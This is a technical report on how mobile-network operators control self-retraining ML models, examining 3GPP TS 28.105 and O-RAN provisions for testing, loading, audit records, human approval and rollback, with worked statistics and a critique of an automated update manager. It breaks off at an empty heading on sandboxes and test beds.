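# Human approval, audit and rollback for self-updating models in critical infrastructure

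## How a deployed model changes itself, and where a person can step in

A self-updating model is a machine learning model whose parameters keep changing after it enters service, without a person starting each change. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Phone networks, power grids, medical devices and vehicles use machine learning models, and software automatically retrains some of them on newer data and replaces the old version with the new one. The usual reason for retraining is drift, the loss of accuracy when live data come to differ from the training data.

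An engineer who updates ordinary software can see which lines of code changed, but a retrained model usually has the same code and different parameters, sometimes millions of them, and reading those gives little idea of how the new version will behave. Operators therefore rely on procedures to control updates. The new version may have to be tested first, and a person may have to approve it. An audit trail may have to record which version ran when, what data went into it, and who or what released it. The operator may also have to be able to roll back a bad update by restoring the last version known to work or a non-AI method.

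*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cyber security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists drift among the risks of using AI in operational technology. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The document links drift to reduced safety and availability, and warns that an audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulation requires one.

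### One update cycle in a mobile network

A phone near the border of two mobile cells could use either. Under the standard rule, it switches when the neighbouring cell's signal is stronger than the current one by a set margin for a set time, however crowded the neighbour is. Operators correct for crowding with the cell individual offset, a number that biases this comparison. A positive offset makes phones more likely to use a cell, and a negative one less likely, without changing the radio signal. Eskandarpour and Soleimani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS Aware Load Balancing*, trained a model in simulation to set these offsets. At regular intervals, the model receives each cell's utilisation, signal quality, delay, packet loss, throughput and recent handovers, and outputs an adjustment within fixed bounds, since abrupt adjustments can make phones switch back and forth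 between cells.

Once an operator deploys a self-updating model, monitoring software compares its results with expectations and looks for drift. Examples of drift are easy to find in phone networks. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021), a study with Verizon co-authors that a later revision extended to four years of data, tracked forecasting models on up to 898 base stations in and around one US city. Error in the traffic-volume forecast jumped in April 2020 with the COVID-19 lockdown, returned to normal later that year, and rose again from March 2021. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes that drift may affect particular cells or travel corridors while the network as a whole looks stable. A monitor that watches only the network average can therefore miss it.

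The next step is deciding whether to retrain. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes retraining only if a drift detector has fired, true outcomes have arrived for at least 70% of the training window, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector fires but either of the other conditions is not met, the software raises an alert and keeps the old model in service.

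The software then selects data, either a recent window or the full history. A drift detector can mistake a broken counter that reports an empty cell for a real change in demand, and a model that retrains on that data learns the fault. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore check the input data separately, for values that freeze, vanish or jump far outside their normal range.

After training, the new version must pass a test, called a validation gate, before it goes into use. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist from Google by Breck, Cai and colleagues, calls for an automated system that must "either bless the model or veto it". It recommends a tight comparison against the previous version to catch sudden drops, and a looser one against a validation set to catch slow decline. Without the second comparison, a model that gets half a percent worse each week could pass every time and still lose 23%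 of its quality in a year. The checklist also asks for results broken down by group, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by half. For a load balancer, the groups would be cells, or kinds of cell, such as those that cover a hospital or a railway line.

A version that passes goes into staged release, starting with a small part of the system. Sadeghian and colleagues give it a fifth of the traffic, then all of it, and keep the old version loaded and scored for comparison. The software rolls back if the new version does worse than the old by a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the input data are corrupt. Load balancing makes such a trial harder to interpret because phones that leave a trial cell move to neighbouring cells, which may still run the old version, so the damage can appear outside the trial area.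 *Guaranteeing and Explaining Stability across Heterogeneous Load Balancing using Calculus Network Dynamics* (2025) describes how instability cascades between base stations as a critical and little-studied problem.

These precautions can worsen overall results. Sadeghian and colleagues tested their scheme on 13 data streams. When the penalty for a retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the staged release, and rollback with it, improved the overall score on 11 of them. The score is the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks, and it weighs every error equally. That suits many businesses, but it is of little use for judging a network in which one rare error could cut off emergency calls.

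3GPP, the body that writes the mobile network standards, has its own version of this cycle. In any version, an organisation can put a person at every step or at none:

| Step | What a person could decide | What software can do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Whether a fall in accuracy matters | Compare accuracy with a threshold |
| Trigger | Whether to retrain, wait or investigate | Retrain on a date or a drift signal |
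| Data selection | Which weeks or cells to leave out | Take the most recent window |
| Training | Whether to change the method or settings | Reuse the previous settings |
| Testing | Whether the results justify release | Pass or veto by fixed thresholds |
| Staged release | Which cells go first, and when to widen | Widen after enough good results |
| Live use | Whether to accept a proposed offset | Apply every offset within bounds |
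| Rollback | Whether to go back, and to which version | Restore the previous version when the new one does worse |

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers in 2021 and 2022 and found that people stepped in mostly at testing and release. Retraining ran automatically, but the engineers reviewed the test results themselves and supervised each promotion to a wider stage by hand. None of the 18 worked on phone networks or power grids. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a synthesis of research on how AI alters the software development life cycle, describes a more automated arrangement, with "human approval reserved for consequential cases", which requires someone to define which cases are consequential.

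### Schedules, thresholds, online learning and vendors

The simplest arrangement is to retrain on fixed dates. This makes reviews easier to plan, but the dates don't depend on whether the model needs retraining. Liu and colleagues retrained their forecasting models for one network every seven days, 169 times in all, and compared them with a model that was never retrained. Retraining reduced average error by 40% for traffic volume but increased it by 48% for the rate of dropped calls, probably because that rate rises in bursts and the most recent two weeks were a poor guide to what followed.

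Threshold-triggered retraining starts only when a measured change crosses a set limit, which a reviewer can read. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared it with monthly retraining for capacity forecasts at an industrial partner and found that in most situations it took less time with little loss of accuracy, though the monthly schedule was still better for some data series. *ADORN* (2026), a design for Open RAN (an approach to building radio networks from interoperable parts made by different suppliers), replaces the threshold with a second learned model, so a person who wanted to approve the trigger would have to approve that model. With experience, the second model went from triggering roughly four to six retrainings per training episode to between one and three, compared with eight under a policy of always retraining.

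With online learning, a model updates while in operation, so there is no separate new version to inspect before use. The traffic predictor in *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) makes small parameter changes continually and larger ones when its errors show drift. *Morpheus* (2025), a predictor of network response times for load balancing, updates some kinds of model this way and compares the error before and after each update. If the error rises by more than 10%, it starts a fresh training run on revised inputs instead of restoring the previous model. An operator who wants a check before release can let a copy learn in the background and release tested snapshots of it, which amounts to scheduled retraining.

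Vendors can also push updates. The vendor trains the new version elsewhere, perhaps with a full review of its own, and the operator's equipment installs it without anyone at the operator starting the change. The operator may not have the training data or a copy of the old version. The product and the contract determine whether the operator can delay an update, try it in a few cells or refuse it.

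### Approving an action, a change or a policy

Rules on human oversight often leave open what the human approves. A person may approve a single action, as when the load balancer proposes a higher offset for one cell and an engineer accepts or declines it. A person may also approve a change to the model, here called approval of the update, by reviewing the new version's test results and allowing it into use. The third option is to approve the policy for changes in advance. Such a pre-authorised change plan sets out which data updates may use, which tests a version must pass and how far its behaviour may move, and any version within those limits needs no further assessment.

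Each can exist without the others. An engineer may confirm every offset while the model that proposes them changes overnight, and months of experience of when to trust its proposals then relate to a model that has been replaced. A person may also examine a version carefully, then release it to make thousands of adjustments a day that nobody sees. *RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), a guide to managing learned models in open radio networks with co-authors at BT, concedes that human oversight of each decision may be the most thorough method for an operator, but rejects it as "not scalable".

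Approving a policy scales best, but the approval is only as good as the tests in the policy. A policy of retraining weekly on the latest two weeks of data would have authorised all 169 versions of the dropped-call model in the study by Liu and colleagues. A policy that also required each version to beat its predecessor on recent data might have stopped some of them.

### Why rollback is harder than reinstalling old software

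Unlike an old release of a billing program, which still adds up bills correctly, an old model may no longer fit the data. Under the conditions that Sadeghian and colleagues set, retraining starts only after the current model has lost accuracy, so a rollback restores a model with a known fault. That can still be the better choice if the new version is worse. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on more recent periods sometimes did worse because conditions had swung back towards an earlier state. This is a reason to keep several old versions, though choosing between them takes more judgement than restoring the previous one.

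Other models may also have adapted to the new version. Li and colleagues describe how, when several models learn at once in one network, each forms part of the conditions under which the others learn. If one load balancer has run for a month, its neighbours have adjusted to the phones it sends them. Restoring the previous version then creates a combination that nobody has tested and that may never have run.

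A model also depends on the software that turns raw measurements into inputs. If that software has switched from reporting load as a count to reporting it as a percentage, the old model will still run but give nonsense. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore treats the whole configuration, including data transformations, as what should be rolled back.

Rolling back a model requires that the old version still exists. Breck and colleagues note that training often cannot be reproduced, because random starting values and the order in which parallel processes handle the data can yield a different model from the same inputs. An operator who kept the data and the code but not the parameters may be unable to rebuild the model that ran last week. Storing old parameters is cheap, and some designs do it. The network simulator in *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive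 Network Digital Twin* (2025) archives the old parameters when retraining ends and then loads the new ones automatically.

Storing an earlier version of a model does not guarantee a successful rollback. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback in embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot, by adding sensor noise, delays and other disturbances after an upgrade. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, and performance recovered only partly afterwards. That figure will not carry over to a phone network, but a failure rate of about one in five is a good reason to rehearse rollbacks. Five of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept older or simpler models to fall back on. A load balancer can fall back on fixed offsets, which are simpler still, if someone has kept suitable values.

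### How many tests, and how many reviewers

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a version's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the version fails with probability p on each test, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so the 1 in 100,000 target requires about 300,000 tests. If one test fails, the total required rises to about 474,000.

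Suppose the load balancer sets one offset a minute in each cell. A single trial cell would need 208 days to supply 300,000 decisions. Thirty trial cells would need a week, but on a weekly retraining schedule the next version would be ready by then and the count would start again. Even these estimates are optimistic, because consecutive minutes in one cell resemble each other and are not independent tests. Replaying recorded or simulated traffic is much faster, but the bound then covers only the conditions in the replay, and live conditions drift away from them. When a model is retrained frequently, a gate can show that a new version is about as accurate as the old one, but it can rarely show that serious failures are very rare.

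As a second illustration, suppose an operator runs 2,000 models, retrains each one weekly and asks a reviewer to spend 15 minutes on every new version. The reviews would take 500 hours a week, or about 71 hours a day including weekends. That would require nine people each day, working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else.

Real networks can be larger. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) considered one model per base station in a network of more than 13,000, and found that accuracy in predicting dropped calls fell by 12% when a model trained on one hour's data was used in the next hour. At the same 15 minutes per model, weekly review would take 3,250 hours a week. Hourly review would take 78,000 hours a day, which rules it out. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model per forecast for all base stations. A person could review that model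 in 15 minutes a week, but a bad version would reach every station.

An operator can also have people review only the versions that a rule flags, but oversight then depends heavily on the rule. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that the usual response was to ignore them. Whether a 15-minute review would catch a bad version at all is a separate empirical question.

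### What to ask of a rule

A requirement for "human oversight" or "change management" can therefore mean very different things in practice. Six questions help distinguish these requirements. Is the rule binding or advisory? Who gives approval (a named person, the vendor, a regulator or an automatic gate), and do they approve an action, a change or a policy? What must be tested before release, and must the results be compared with the previous version, compared with a fixed standard, or checked separately for each group of users or cells? Must rollback be possible, and must someone have tried it? What must be recorded, and would the record be enough to identify the version running when a failure occurred and restore the one before it? Who checks compliance, the operator or an outside body with the power to inspect?

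## The mobile network standard: 3GPP's rules for retraining and loading models

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) brings together operators and equipment makers and publishes specifications for mobile networks in numbered releases. Taksande, Kiran and colleagues report in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) that 3GPP has been adding machine learning to its 5G standards since Release 18, and that in December 2025 it was finishing Release 19 and starting Release 20. 3GPP's rules for managing the models are in specification TS 28.105. ETSI, a European standards institute that republishes 3GPP's work, published version 19.3.0 in October 2025 as *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). The rules cover load balancing between cells (the example in the previous section), energy saving, handovers and network analytics.

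3GPP cannot compel anyone to follow a specification. A specification becomes binding when an operator requires conformance as a condition of purchase, or when a vendor declares that a product conforms and a customer relies on that declaration. The published text disclaims any warranty that it is sufficient or that it conforms to any law. Operators' legal duties come from telecom law. The O-RAN Alliance and the ITU have their own documents on managing models.

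In the text, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Plain statements of fact create no requirement. Most of the "shall" sentences about models require the product to have a capability that lets its user do something, but they do not require the user to use it. A vendor must build a way to set a policy for loading new models, but the product still conforms if an operator ignores it or sets the pass mark at zero.

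| Step | What the product offers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A way to set the thresholds that trigger it | Shall |
| Testing | Ways to request a test, set a policy for tests and get the results | Shall |
| Emulation | Reports from a trial run outside the live network | Should |
| Loading | Ways to request it, set a policy for it, follow it and control it | Shall |
| Registration | A record of each model that other software can look up | Should |
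| Update control | Ways to request, suspend or cancel an update and learn its expected benefit | Should |
| Activation | A way to switch a model-based function on or off | Should |
| Faults in live use | A way to identify a model that may be harming the network | Should |

### Producers and consumers

TS 28.105 describes each step as a management service with a producer and a consumer. The producer is the software that does the work, such as training or testing a model. The consumer requests the work, sets conditions for it or receives the results. For a load balancer, the training producer could run in the operator's central management system or inside the base station.

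A clause that gives a decision to the consumer does not require a person to make it, because the consumer may be an operator's staff, a network function or another piece of management software. An engineer who clicks a button to load a new version is a consumer, and so is a script that sends the same request every night. The requirements usually specify an "authorized" consumer, but this concerns access rights, not whether a person is involved. Each training request has a field for its source, which can contain the identifier of a piece of network equipment.

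### Retraining at a threshold

A consumer can request retraining, or the producer can start it. The product must let the consumer set thresholds for when the producer does so, such as when a forecasting model's accuracy falls below 90%. When live accuracy falls below that threshold, the producer selects the data, trains the model and sends the results, with a new version number, to any consumer that has subscribed to them. The product must also let a consumer suspend and resume the training.

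The producer may also start retraining when no threshold has been crossed, because new data show a change in the network or in response to feedback. An operator who wants the thresholds to be the only trigger would need the vendor's agreement.

The consumer also has limited control over the training data. It can propose data, but the producer may use all, some or none of it and add its own. The training report must state whether the producer used new data and which of the consumer's data it used. The report has no field for data the producer chose itself, although the model's own record can identify the equipment that supplied that data. TS 28.105 recommends, but does not require, that the training software try to detect errors in its input, such as missing or late measurements, and that the consumer be told if a model has trained on faulty data. Both recommendations address the danger illustrated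 by the broken counter in the previous section.

### Testing and the optional emulation

After training, the producer tests the new version on data that was not used to train it. The consumer can request the test, or the producer can start it under a policy set by the consumer, which may limit the testing hours and the number of attempts. The consumer can also set performance requirements in advance and have the producer retrain and retest any version that falls short.

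The limit on attempts reduces the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck. Suppose each retrained version is not good enough but has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the producer retrains and tests 20 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a limit of three attempts, it is about 14%.

The product must be able to report how the model performed, and the standard suggests measures such as accuracy and mean squared error. The standard sets no minimum score or number of samples, and it doesn't require a comparison with the previous version or separate results for different situations. The same software may both train and test the model. The producer selects the test data, and the standard test request, unlike the training request, has no field for a consumer to propose data. An operator who wants every version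 tested on data from last year's flood would have to arrange it outside the standard interface.

The next step is emulation, in which the model runs in an imitation of the network so that the operator can see how it behaves before it affects real calls. This can reveal problems that a test on stored data misses, such as harm to other functions in the network. For a load balancer, emulation could show that moving phones out of one cell crowds a neighbouring cell.

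TS 28.105 warns that deploying a trained or tested model directly may harm the live network, because the live environment is not identical to the one in which the model was trained or tested. Yet the standard makes emulation before deployment optional and does not specify how an emulation starts. An operator can therefore conform to the standard and send every new version straight from testing to live use.

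### Loading a version without a specific request

Loading makes a trained model available to the software that will use it. A consumer can request that a particular version be loaded. To allow "more autonomous AI/ML operations", TS 28.105 also permits the producer to load a version without a specific request. The consumer then controls loading through a policy it set beforehand, a simple form of pre-authorised change plan.

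The text gives three examples of what such a policy could contain: a threshold for the new model's test performance, a threshold for the current model's live performance, and a schedule of permitted times. The standard format has two thresholds, one for each model, and the producer may load the new version only when all the conditions are met. An operator could, for example, require a test score of at least 95% from the new version and live accuracy below 90% from the current one. These conditions would prevent needless replacements, but they would not show that the new version is better, because the two scores come from different data. The text does not specify whether the producer may load a version if the consumer has set no policy.

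The policy format also provides for staged release through an ordered list of cells, areas or time windows. The model becomes active in the first entry and moves on to the next if the policy's conditions still hold. The list is mandatory, but one entry covering the whole network would satisfy the requirement. The format has no field for how long a model must run in one area before it moves to the next.

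A consumer must be able to control the loading while it is under way, and the standard mentions cancelling and suspending it. But the detailed data definitions list the switches for both as optional, so a buyer who wants them should specify them in the contract.

A larger gap appears when a model is trained and used in the same base station. TS 28.105 allows this for load balancing, and notes that a separate deployment step may then be unnecessary. But the policy applies to loading, so if the new parameters are already in place, it is unclear when the producer would check the policy or when a person could intervene.

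### Registration, updates and the audit trail

Registration is meant to keep track of the many versions that frequent retraining produces. The producer should record each model's details, such as its version, date, target function and intended environment. When conditions change suddenly, a consumer could then recall an earlier version that suits them. This would help when conditions return towards an earlier state, as they did in the study by Liu and colleagues. But registration is only a recommendation, and no clause specifies how many old versions to keep or for how long. A consumer can also ask the system to delete a model.

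The deletion rules weaken the audit trail further. The product must delete a test request once the test has finished. In the standard format, the request identifies the model, and the test report refers only to the request. After the deletion, the report's standard fields no longer show which version was tested. A separate file with the detailed results may show it, but the vendor decides that file's format.

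Update reports can record how much an update improved performance, but they might not outlast the update. The product must delete an update request once the update has finished, and it deletes the report along with the request. Read literally, this rule removes the report just when an auditor might need it. Notifications of these deletions are optional. An operator who wants a lasting audit trail has to copy these records elsewhere before they are deleted.

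With update control, unlike loading, the consumer can ask for better performance without choosing a model. The producer may respond by loading an existing model, downloading software or a parameter file, or starting a retraining, and the consumer may not know which it did. A person who approves such a request approves a result rather than a particular version, although the request has an optional field for naming a version. The consumer can also set a deadline or limit how often updates occur.

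The specification also lets an update request state a minimum performance gain over the old version, and a new version that does not achieve it "shall not be applied". This is close to the comparison with the previous version that Breck and colleagues recommend. However, the field is optional, and the table that defines it uses "should" where the main clause has "shall". If the minimum is set to 0%, the new version can be applied even if it brings no noticeable improvement.

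Some functions may also download new versions of their own models, such as when a vendor pushes an update. The product should then be able to notify the consumer that a new version is available and what gain to expect. This recommendation does not give the operator a right to refuse the update.

### Human approval and rollback

None of the update or activation requirements mentions a human approver. For load balancing, TS 28.105 describes a consumer that monitors network performance and decides when to switch the model-based function on or off, but it also says a policy can trigger the same actions. Software can therefore fill every role from the first threshold to live use.

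An operator can still require a person's approval. It could have new versions loaded only on request, allow only a few named engineers to send that request, and have the vendor disable the producer's ability to load versions without one. The standard's mandatory features are enough for the first step. The second depends on how the operator sets up access rights, and the third on what the vendor agrees to.

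The on/off switch is a weaker way to approve models because it controls the whole function, and the standard record for an individual model has no switch. An engineer who turns it off stops the use of machine learning for that task, including any older model that was working well.

TS 28.105 describes rollback. If a model is harming the network, the operator may need to switch off the model-based function or replace the model with an earlier one that performed better, in either case without interrupting service. The requirement attached to this passage is only that the system should be able to help an authorised consumer identify which model may be at fault. Nothing requires the operator to restore an earlier version, to do so within a set time, or to rehearse doing so.

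The mandatory loading function could carry out a rollback, because a consumer can request an old version as easily as a new one, provided the operator has kept it. The policy format has conditions for loading a new version but none for removing it if it performs badly, so the decision to roll back is left to the person or system monitoring the network.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, the training software scores the results, and the model gradually learns which actions score well. Eskandarpour and Soleimani trained their load balancer this way in a simulator. If a model learns this way in a live network, some of its errors affect real calls.

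TS 28.105 warns that exploration, in which a reinforcement learning model tries actions to learn from their effects, may lead to unsafe operation and degrade the network. It calls for limits on the settings the model may try. For a load balancer, that could mean a maximum offset for each cell. It also calls for fall-back actions in case the model behaves unexpectedly, and suggests switching to a method without reinforcement learning, returning to the previous time step or stopping the learning.

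The formal requirements are weaker than this description. They recommend, but do not require, that a consumer be able to set the permitted range of settings, the parts of the network that the learning may affect and the network performance that it must preserve. The standard format for reinforcement learning requests has optional fields for the affected area and performance limits, but none for the range of settings. The recommendations do not cover fall-back actions, and the producer can determine which one to take if performance goes outside its limits.

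The text distinguishes offline and online modes. In offline mode, the model learns from data that other software has already collected, and the new version may go through testing and emulation before use. Online mode is the online learning described in the previous section. The model learns continuously from its own actions and applies what it learns in real time, so there may be no distinct test or emulation step. If the training software and the model in use are in different places, new versions may pass between them without an outside trigger.

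A note in the specification says that the current release does not support online mode. The standard does not ban the technique, so a vendor could still sell a product that learns online, but the operator would have no standard controls for that mode. The specification already includes some of what online mode would need. It lets a consumer choose a real network as the training environment and set limits on how far performance may fall there.

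In offline mode, a model can still be trained on data from a live network where the current version is already making decisions. If the producer repeatedly collects a week of results, trains a new version and loads it, the model is in effect retrained on a schedule, and the policies for testing and loading can apply to each version.

It is unclear whether Release 20 will support online mode. NEC's *Revised Study on AI/ML management phase 3* (2025) gives Release 20 as the potential target for the next stage of this work. Ericsson's *Use case on enhancing Reinforcement Learning with performance targets* (November 2025) proposed an addition to the study, on the grounds that the thresholds in the current specification set only safe boundaries and not the performance the model should aim for, which a designer needs to know to set its rewards. A follow-up, 3GPP's *Add solution for use case on enhancing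 RL with performance targets* (2026), was still a proposal for the study report. Under 3GPP's drafting rules, technical reports do not use "shall", so the study cannot create a mandatory requirement. That would take a change to the specification.

### How a 99% score can hide a complete failure

Suppose an operator sets its loading policy to accept any version of its load-balancing model that passes at least 95% of 10,000 test samples. Each sample is a recorded network situation, and the model passes if its proposed offsets keep every cell within set limits when the situation is replayed. Of the 10,000 samples, 100 come from emergencies in which thousands of people tried to call at once.

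If a new version fails all 100 emergency samples in a 10,000-sample test but passes the rest, it scores 99%. This meets the policy's 95% threshold, so the producer loads it. The threshold allows 500 failures, whether they are scattered at random or all come from the situation that matters most.

Ordinary choices about training data could produce such a version. TS 28.105 lets a consumer specify whether training should disregard samples at the extremes of the data range, because outliers can pull a model away from the pattern in most of the data. Emergency congestion is by definition extreme, so an operator who excludes outliers to get a steadier model for everyday traffic may be removing the only examples of an emergency.

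Comparing the new version with the old one might not reveal the problem. Suppose the current version passes 95 of the emergency samples and 9,705 of the others, for a score of 98%. The new version scores one percentage point higher, so it would satisfy a requirement that each version be at least as good as the last. A staged release would probably miss the problem too, since a few weeks in a few cells are unlikely to include an emergency.

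A better policy would score the emergency samples separately. It could require a new version to pass at least 95 of the 100, and to do no worse on them than the version in service. The version in the example scores zero, so it would be rejected. The policy could also send any version that fails to an engineer, so that the producer does not just keep retraining until a version passes.

Even if a version passes all 100 samples in this group, the 3/n rule from the previous section gives 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such situations. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 samples without a failure, and they would need to come from many different emergencies to count as independent tests. Few operators will have enough real cases, which is a strong reason to require emulation for this group even though the standard does not.

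The standard policy format cannot easily express this rule because it has only one threshold for the new model, and the standard performance score applies to each type of output, not each type of situation. However, a successful test gives the consumer the model's output for every sample, so the operator's own software could calculate the emergency score if the test included emergency samples and the vendor's file labels them. The operator would then turn off producer-initiated loading and request loading only for versions that pass both checks.

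## Open radio networks and what operators do in practice

Open RAN lets operators combine parts from different suppliers. It also adds a controller that runs third-party applications, some of which are learned models. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group of operators, equipment makers and researchers, writes the specifications. Like 3GPP specifications, these bind a supplier only if a customer's contract requires conformance.

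Approving the update is complicated because one company may have written the load-balancing application and another may supply the controller that retrains it, while the operator answers to customers if calls fail.

### Fast decisions and slow updates

The controller has two parts. The non-real-time controller uses applications called rApps for decisions that can take longer than a second. The near-real-time controller uses xApps for decisions that take between 10 milliseconds and a second. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run in the base station and respond in under 10 milliseconds. A load balancer could be an rApp that adjusts offsets every few minutes or an xApp that adjusts them every second. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) follows an energy-saving model through this architecture, from registration to radio control, and then to updates based on network measurements.

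An engineer can't approve an action that has to happen within a second, but has time to review a model update. A model that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds can keep its current parameters for a week while someone examines the next version. Fast control loops are therefore a reason to automate a model's actions, but not the release of its updates. The pressure to automate releases comes from the number of models and how quickly they drift.

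Applications can also depend on each other. *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain in which an rApp forecasts traffic, one xApp uses the forecast to divide capacity between services, and another xApp uses the forecast and that division to schedule transmissions. If the rApp retrains and its forecasts rise by 10%, both xApps receive inputs that their tests may never have covered, although neither xApp has changed. A validation gate that checks only the accuracy of the rApp's forecasts would not detect this.

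### The O-RAN Alliance's workflow

The Alliance adopted testing before deployment early on. *Intelligence and Learning in O-RAN for Data-driven NextG Cellular Networks* (2020) reports that the Alliance requires developers to train and validate every model offline first. Training usually starts from random parameters, so a model that began learning in a live network could cause outages. A model can still learn online, in the near-real-time controller, if it first trains on recorded data. The offline test then covers only the starting version, and a month later the model may be running on parameters that nobody tested.

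According to *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, an undated set of unofficial notes on the Alliance's workflow, a "designer" tells the controller to start deploying a model after it passes validation. If performance later falls, the controller can notify the designer that the model needs an update. The designer is presumably a person or a team, so a human would approve a new version before it goes live. The notes also describe a form of rollback for online learning. A repository keeps a backup model, and if the current model degrades severely, the training software can request an earlier version that performed well.

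The Alliance's specifications for R1, the interface between rApps and the non-real-time controller, include no such designer at the point of release. ETSI's *O-RAN R1 interface Use Cases and Requirements* (2026), which republishes the Alliance's text, lists 12 requirements for machine learning services, 11 with "shall" and one with "should". The requirements cover training, registration, deployment, performance reports and similar functions, but not testing, human approval or rollback.

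An rApp requests deployment of an updated model when it determines that deployment is needed. It sends its own identifier, the model's identifier and the place where the model should run. The controller checks that the rApp has permission, starts the deployment and reports the result. As in 3GPP's standard, this authorisation checks access rights. The specification does not define the deployment procedure itself, so an operator could add a test or a human approval there. The R1 procedure has no step that enforces testing before deployment, but the specification covers only one interface, and the general principle of testing first may still apply.

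The Alliance's version numbers can leave another gap in change control. ETSI's *O-RAN R1 interface General Aspects and Principles* (2026) defines a model's identifier as a name, a model version and an "artifact version". If the developer upgrades the model, the model version changes and the upgrade arrives in a new application package. If software retrains the model, only the artifact version changes. If an operator applies change control only to new packages, a load balancer that retrains weekly would go through it once, on arrival, and then produce 52 unchecked versions in a year. An operator who wants a person to approve retrained versions has to apply change control to the artifact version.

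The numbering does help with rollback and the audit trail. Because the identifier includes the artifact version, an rApp can specify an exact retrained version. It can also subscribe to notices that a version has been stored or deleted, and to alerts when live performance falls below a threshold. However, as under 3GPP's rules, authorised software can delete old versions, and there is no minimum number that must be kept.

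The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) finds that the Alliance's workflow defines the main stages of a model's life and a catalogue of models, but that several management procedures are still in development. The survey also finds no common conventions for the gates that a new reinforcement learning policy must pass or for rolling one back. O-RAN SC's *AI/ML Framework* describes the open-source version of the workflow as an initial implementation that needs another project to manage a model's whole life cycle.

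Delaying retraining for review can weaken security. In a security update, the O-RAN Alliance (2026) lists "model agility via retraining" among its protective measures for machine learning. If attackers have found inputs that fool the current version of a model, that version stays exposed while its replacement waits for approval. An operator could write a faster procedure for such cases, with a shorter review and a smaller initial release.

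### An update manager without an approver

The R1 documents specify registration, storage, training and deployment requests, but leave the decision to release a model version to the application and the operator. Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge*, go further than the survey and say that O-RAN leaves model life-cycle management unspecified. This overstates the gap in the R1 documents, though it is closer to the truth for release decisions.

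Their proposal is to have software learn when to update. Training jobs in the cloud produce new versions, and a repository records each version's accuracy, reliability, security score and computing needs. After every request to a model, an update manager checks whether a newer version exists and decides whether to keep the current one or replace it. The manager uses reinforcement learning, with a table that estimates the long-term reward of each choice in each situation. The reward is

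R = −(1 − α)(w₁ψ + w₂σ) + αw₃υ

where ψ is delay, σ is the disruption that updates cause, υ is accuracy, and the weights are w₁ = 0.025, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 2. The number α sets how much accuracy counts against delay and disruption.

The choice of α can decide whether a version goes live. In the simulation, a major release raises accuracy by about 2% and lowers stability by about the same amount. If the two are on the same scale and delay does not change, the immediate reward rises only if 2α > 1 − α, or α is above one third. The release would therefore raise the reward at α = 0.5 and lower it at α = 0.01. The paper gives α = 0.01 in connection with the learning table, but it is unclear whether the same value applies in the reward. Whoever sets α is approving a policy for all later updates, and a reviewer would find it hard to tell from the number alone which updates that policy allows.

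Bensalem and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with six models, two each for rApps, xApps and dApps, and up to 2,000 versions. They compared it with always updating, never updating, updating at random, and updating only when the server's load was below half. Always updating gave the highest accuracy and the lowest stability. The learned policy rarely updated the dApps, which kept them very stable. It updated the rApps and xApps more often, and with better accuracy than the random and load-based strategies. Median delays for the dApps stayed between 10 and 12 milliseconds under every strategy.

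Much of this follows from the simulator's design, in which each new version is more accurate and faster than the last, but less stable. The results show that software can learn to balance those effects, but they give no evidence about bad versions, because the simulation contains none. The manager also cannot roll back, since it can only keep a version or move to the next. If each version had a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful, the chance of producing at least one harmful version in 2,000 would be 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%, and a manager that had installed one could replace it only with a later version.

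No person approves a release in this design. The paper includes a user in a diagram and mentions that versions go into use "after validation", but it does not describe the validation or give the user a part in it. Although the repository stores a security score, the reward has no security term. Bensalem and colleagues leave adding one, and trials on a physical test bed, to future work.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) proposes more safeguards. Its controller starts retraining when enough new data have arrived, but an updated model must pass checks on its licence, explainability and test coverage before the system signs and distributes it. Applications can pin a version, which lets them return to a policy known to work. The signature helps an auditor confirm which file passed the checks, but it doesn't show that a person approved the update, because software can also sign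 files.

### Sandboxes and test beds

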